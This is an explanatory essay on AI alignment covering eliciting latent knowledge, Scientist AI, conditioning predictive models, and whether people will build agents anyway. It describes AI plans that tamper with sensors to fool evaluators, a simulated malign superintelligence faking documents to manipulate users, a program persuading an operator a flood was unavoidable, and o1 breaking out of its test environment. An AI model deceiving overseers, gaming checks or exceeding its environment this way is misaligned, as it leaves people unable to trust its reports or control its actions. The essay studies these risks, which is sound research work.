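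The most promising protection is to ask the predictor about side effects. Before sending the plan to the board, the planner could ask, "Will the board underestimate the flood risk?" An honest predictor would give a high probability for the misleading report, and the planner could reject that report. But somebody has to think of the question, and any list of forbidden side effects will have gaps. The answer also has to describe the world, not just what people will see.

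### Cameras that show the wrong thing

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this last difficulty with the SmartVault, an imaginary building that protects a diamond. People can't follow the complicated action sequences that operate the vault's many moving parts, so an AI predicts what a camera will show after each sequence. A second model predicts how people would judge that footage, and a search picks the sequence with the best predicted judgement.

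If a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the lens, the camera records the same footage as it would if the diamond were safe. If tampering with the camera is easier than stopping thieves, the search may find a sequence of actions that tampers with it. To predict the footage, the predictor must have computed that the tampering would happen. That knowledge is latent, meaning that it affects the prediction but doesn't appear in it.

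More cameras make tampering harder, but a stronger search might find a plan that fools them all. Christiano and colleagues also object to people having to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system. They would prefer to ask the predictor, "Is the diamond still there?" Developers could train an extra component, the reporter, to answer by reading the predictor's internal calculations. They would train it on simple cases where people know the truth, then use it on cases people can't judge.

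Two kinds of reporter would do equally well in training. A direct translator converts what the predictor has computed into human terms. For example, the predictor might store what is at every point in space, and the translator would search those points for the diamond. A human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the footage. Both give the right answer in simple cases, but when the footage falsely shows the diamond in place, the translator reports that it is gone and the simulator reports that it is there.

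Errors in the training data make the simulator more likely. Suppose people label 100,000 cases and get 1 percent of them wrong. A perfect translator would disagree with the 1,000 wrong labels, while a perfect simulator would reproduce them and so have the lower training error.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalises the problem using causal diagrams. It also treats giving answers that people would judge true as a natural way for an agent to generalise from its training. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes a way to avoid relying on the reporter's answers. Researchers would use cases without tampering to find the normal reason why the predicted footage shows a diamond, then check whether the same reason explains the footage that a new plan produces. This requires a way to identify reasons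 inside a network.

Researchers have some evidence about how well current models report what they know. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites work that found patterns related to truth in language models' internal activity without using labelled answers. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred models' beliefs from many of their responses. For the best models, a single stated probability gave over 90 percent of the predictive performance of the full inferred belief. Weaker models did significantly worse. This is encouraging for everyday questions, but the method infers beliefs from the models' outputs, so it can't detect knowledge that affects none of those outputs.

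Even without a solution, a predictor of camera footage can give useful warnings. Hubinger and colleagues note that people can't trust a prediction that the world will look wonderful after a powerful AI is released, but can probably trust a prediction that it will look ruined. A planner could therefore reject a plan because its predicted results looked bad, but could not approve one just because they looked good.

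### What Scientist AI adds

Scientist AI uses the same language for hidden facts as for recorded ones, so people can ask it how probable "The diamond is in the vault" is, as well as "The camera shows a diamond." When it reasons through the Explainer, it also has to state the hidden facts it relies on, such as "Something is covering the lens." An explanation that sounds good but does not support the answer would make the Predictor's probabilities inconsistent, which the training objective penalises.

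This works only if the Predictor has learned to take such sentences literally. Otherwise it is still a human simulator. Quick answers produced without the Explainer also come with no chain of reasoning to check.

Bengio and colleagues concede that they have not fully resolved the problem, because an inner optimiser could give coherent explanations while distorting the answers that matter for safety. They argue that their safety bound doesn't require a full solution, but nobody has shown that the bound's assumptions hold.

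### Agents inside the model

A predictor can also output harmful plans without an attached search procedure, because a good model of history or text has to predict what schemers do and say. Increasingly, it also has to predict what AI systems write.

Hubinger and colleagues compare a language model to a predictor of camera footage. Its "camera" is the whole process that turns events in the world into training text. A prompt gives the model a record from this camera, and the model infers what kind of world could have produced it. The prompt can't directly give the model a fact about the world. For example, a prompt that begins "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" establishes only that a document with this title exists. A researcher, a novelist or an AI could have written it.

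The likely author of a work depends on its quality. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game of chess would have come from exceptional human players, but by 2022 it would almost certainly have come from a computer. In one of the researchers' examples, GPT-3.5 wrote an article about the future of AI and attributed it to "an AI writer" at the end, although its fine-tuning may have made this more likely.

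A request for superhuman work may lead the model to predict what a malign superintelligence would write. Suppose the model puts the probability that one already exists at 1 in 10,000, and predicts that it would fake whatever document the user asks for. The predicted author is then the AI about 1 percent of the time if people would produce such a document with probability 1 in 100, and about 99 percent of the time if that probability is 1 in a million. This is a worst case, since a real superintelligence might have no interest in that document. A weak model would also imitate a superintelligence badly, though Hubinger and colleagues think that even its best guess could be dangerous.

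### Conditioning with care

Hubinger and colleagues asked how people could safely use a powerful predictor before anyone solves the latent knowledge problem. Their main proposal is that users ask it to predict useful human work, such as AI safety research, instead of using it to plan. The predictions would be for circumstances where a human author is likely. They considered many ways to make a human author more likely, or to make an AI author less harmful.

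| Strategy | Main limit |
|---|---|
| Accept only proofs that a computer can check | Few useful answers take this form, and the checker may have flaws |
| Describe a world with less AI, for example after a disaster at chip factories | A superintelligence might already exist and have faked the evidence |
| Train only on older data and predict the past | The model loses recent knowledge |
| Describe a world where developers build AI by a safer method | Someone has to know which method is safer |
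| Ask the model how people should question it | That answer might also come from a predicted AI |
| Split the work among many short, separate predictions | Every extra prediction is another chance to get an AI author |
| Remove AI-written text from the training data | Some may remain, and an AI could influence human authors |
| Ask only for work that people could plausibly do | The model's superhuman abilities go unused |

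Small risks accumulate when users split the work into many predictions. If each prediction has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of imitating a malign AI, the chance that at least one of a thousand predictions does so is 63 percent. Users also can't safely feed each result into the next prompt, because an AI is much more likely to have written a year's worth of research that appears overnight.

None of these strategies works for tasks that no conceivable group of people could do, because the model then has to predict that something else did the work. Hubinger and colleagues therefore present careful conditioning as a way to get human-level and slightly superhuman help for a limited period. They also acknowledge that one careful team is not enough, because other teams will probably soon have similar models and might use them less carefully. Even a member of the careful team might use the model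 to predict stock prices in the year they plan to retire, or the lives of their great-grandchildren, and get text that a predicted AI designed to manipulate them.

### After training to act

This approach works only if the model is still a predictor. In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues considered it plausible but uncertain that models trained on human ratings were still predictors. If developers penalise departures from the original model, the ideal result is the original distribution with more weight on highly rated text, which amounts to a predictor with a built-in prompt. Hubinger and colleagues call this the RLHF conditioning hypothesis.

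Training could depart from this ideal in two ways. The original model has to be able to predict people who pursue long-term goals, and further training might adapt the machinery behind those predictions to choose the model's own actions. Or a simple agent that works out what earns rewards might be easier for training to find than an accurate description of a helpful character. Even if the hypothesis holds, people can't easily tell which prompt the training has built in, because "This is a helpful AI" and "This is an AI pretending to be helpful" could earn the same rewards.

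Developers now train leading models much more heavily to complete tasks, so the 2023 argument is weaker when applied to those models. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives an early example in which OpenAI's o1 broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. A model might do this because it predicts what a determined engineer would do, or because training has made it pursue success. The behaviour alone doesn't show which, and careful prompting offers much less protection if the model is pursuing success. The amount of AI-written text on the internet is also growing, which raises the probability a predictive model starts with that the text it is predicting was written by an AI.

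How much this matters depends partly on where the models' abilities come from. Byrnes thinks they come almost entirely from the first stage of training, in which models learn to predict text. If so, developers could return to purely predictive models without losing much ability, and the 2023 strategies would still apply to those models. A commenter objected that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of training, so older evidence for this view may no longer hold.

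### Why people would build the agent anyway

Even if a predictor without goals works perfectly, people may still connect it to a planner and let it act, because they want results more than advice. As Gwern puts it, people want directions only so they can arrive. Similarly, according to the supplement, AI companies make their systems more agentic because users want this and it makes business sense.

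Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose to only answer questions, so with enough data it should do at least as well as a tool. It can also choose what to learn from. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, first learned to predict human moves, but became superhuman only by playing against itself and exploring positions that no person had played.

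This second argument is weaker against Scientist AI than it first appears, because many of the "actions" on Gwern's list take place inside the computer, such as deciding which part of an image to examine or which network design to try. Consequence-invariant training permits these actions if developers judge them by errors on a fixed archive. The argument is stronger when learning requires real-world experiments, which Scientist AI has to leave to people or a scaffold.

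Others reply that predictors will remain important even though people will build agents. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argues that specialised tools will outcompete agents economically despite the advantages of agents. Some participants in online discussions expect large predictive models to supply most of the intelligence, with only a thin layer of agency on top. That would help safety researchers only if the layer stayed easy to inspect, and even a short program that is easy to inspect can be dangerous if it searches for high-scoring plans.

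Byrnes makes a stronger version of the economic case. He expects an enormous market for AIs that can found companies or invent new sciences without human help, and thinks that imitating people will never be enough for this. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. He argues that they could keep making progress for that long only by selecting new ideas according to whether they achieve results, and that this selection would gradually replace what the models had learned from people. A commenter replied that people also keep the ideas that work, yet their social instincts restrain them, and that models might learn both the selection and the restraint by imitation. Neither side has an experiment that settles the question.

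Better predictors could also make the eventual agents more dangerous. *LLMs as a planning overhang*, a forum post, warns that models able to plan but not act will speed up agents once somebody builds them. This weakens the case for using predictors as a substitute for agents more than the case for using them as guardrails, because more agents would need more guardrails. But compulsory checks like those Zhao and colleagues tested are expensive to run, and a company in a hurry could switch them off.

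### Asking for the best action

A 2026 proposal for "reward-free agents", posted on an online forum, is meant to make a system as useful as an agent without reinforcement learning. Developers would train a predictor on text and on questions with known answers, including forecasts whose results arrive later. They would then describe a situation and some values, ask "What is the best action?", and carry out the answer. The predictor would estimate which action people will consider best in hindsight. Its proponent argues that this avoids the conflict between a reward and what people want.

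The proposal includes a test for hidden goals. A person tells the model that if it says "yes", she will put the queen of hearts on the table, and if it says "no", she will pick a card at random. She then asks whether the card will be a heart. "Yes" is certain to be correct, while "no" is correct three times in four. The proponent expects a model that steers events to say "yes" and one without goals to say "no". But both answers are self-consistent, and a model without goals could correctly say "yes" just because it expected itself to, so the test can mistake it for an agent.

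A more serious weakness is that people's opinions in hindsight depend on what they have seen and been told. Suppose the reservoir program can hold the water and, if the valley floods, persuade the operator that nobody could have prevented it. She might then sincerely say that holding was best. The proponent recognises that an action can manipulate the judgement that makes it "best", and suggests training on hand-made examples, such as games that a player can win fairly or by exploiting a bug. A jury of earlier versions of the model and a human reviewer would check new training examples. This might catch crude tricks, but people and models with the same blind spot could all approve a bad example.

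The later stages also weaken the separation between predicting and acting. The system would act, people or an earlier version would judge the results, and the next version would learn from the actions they judged best. Even without a numerical reward, that is close to the feedback loop that consequence-invariant training is meant to prevent. Asking for the best plan also requires the network to compare plans internally, using an interpretation of "best" that nobody can read. If the operator instead asks what would follow from holding and from releasing, the comparison and the scores stay outside the predictor, where she can check them.
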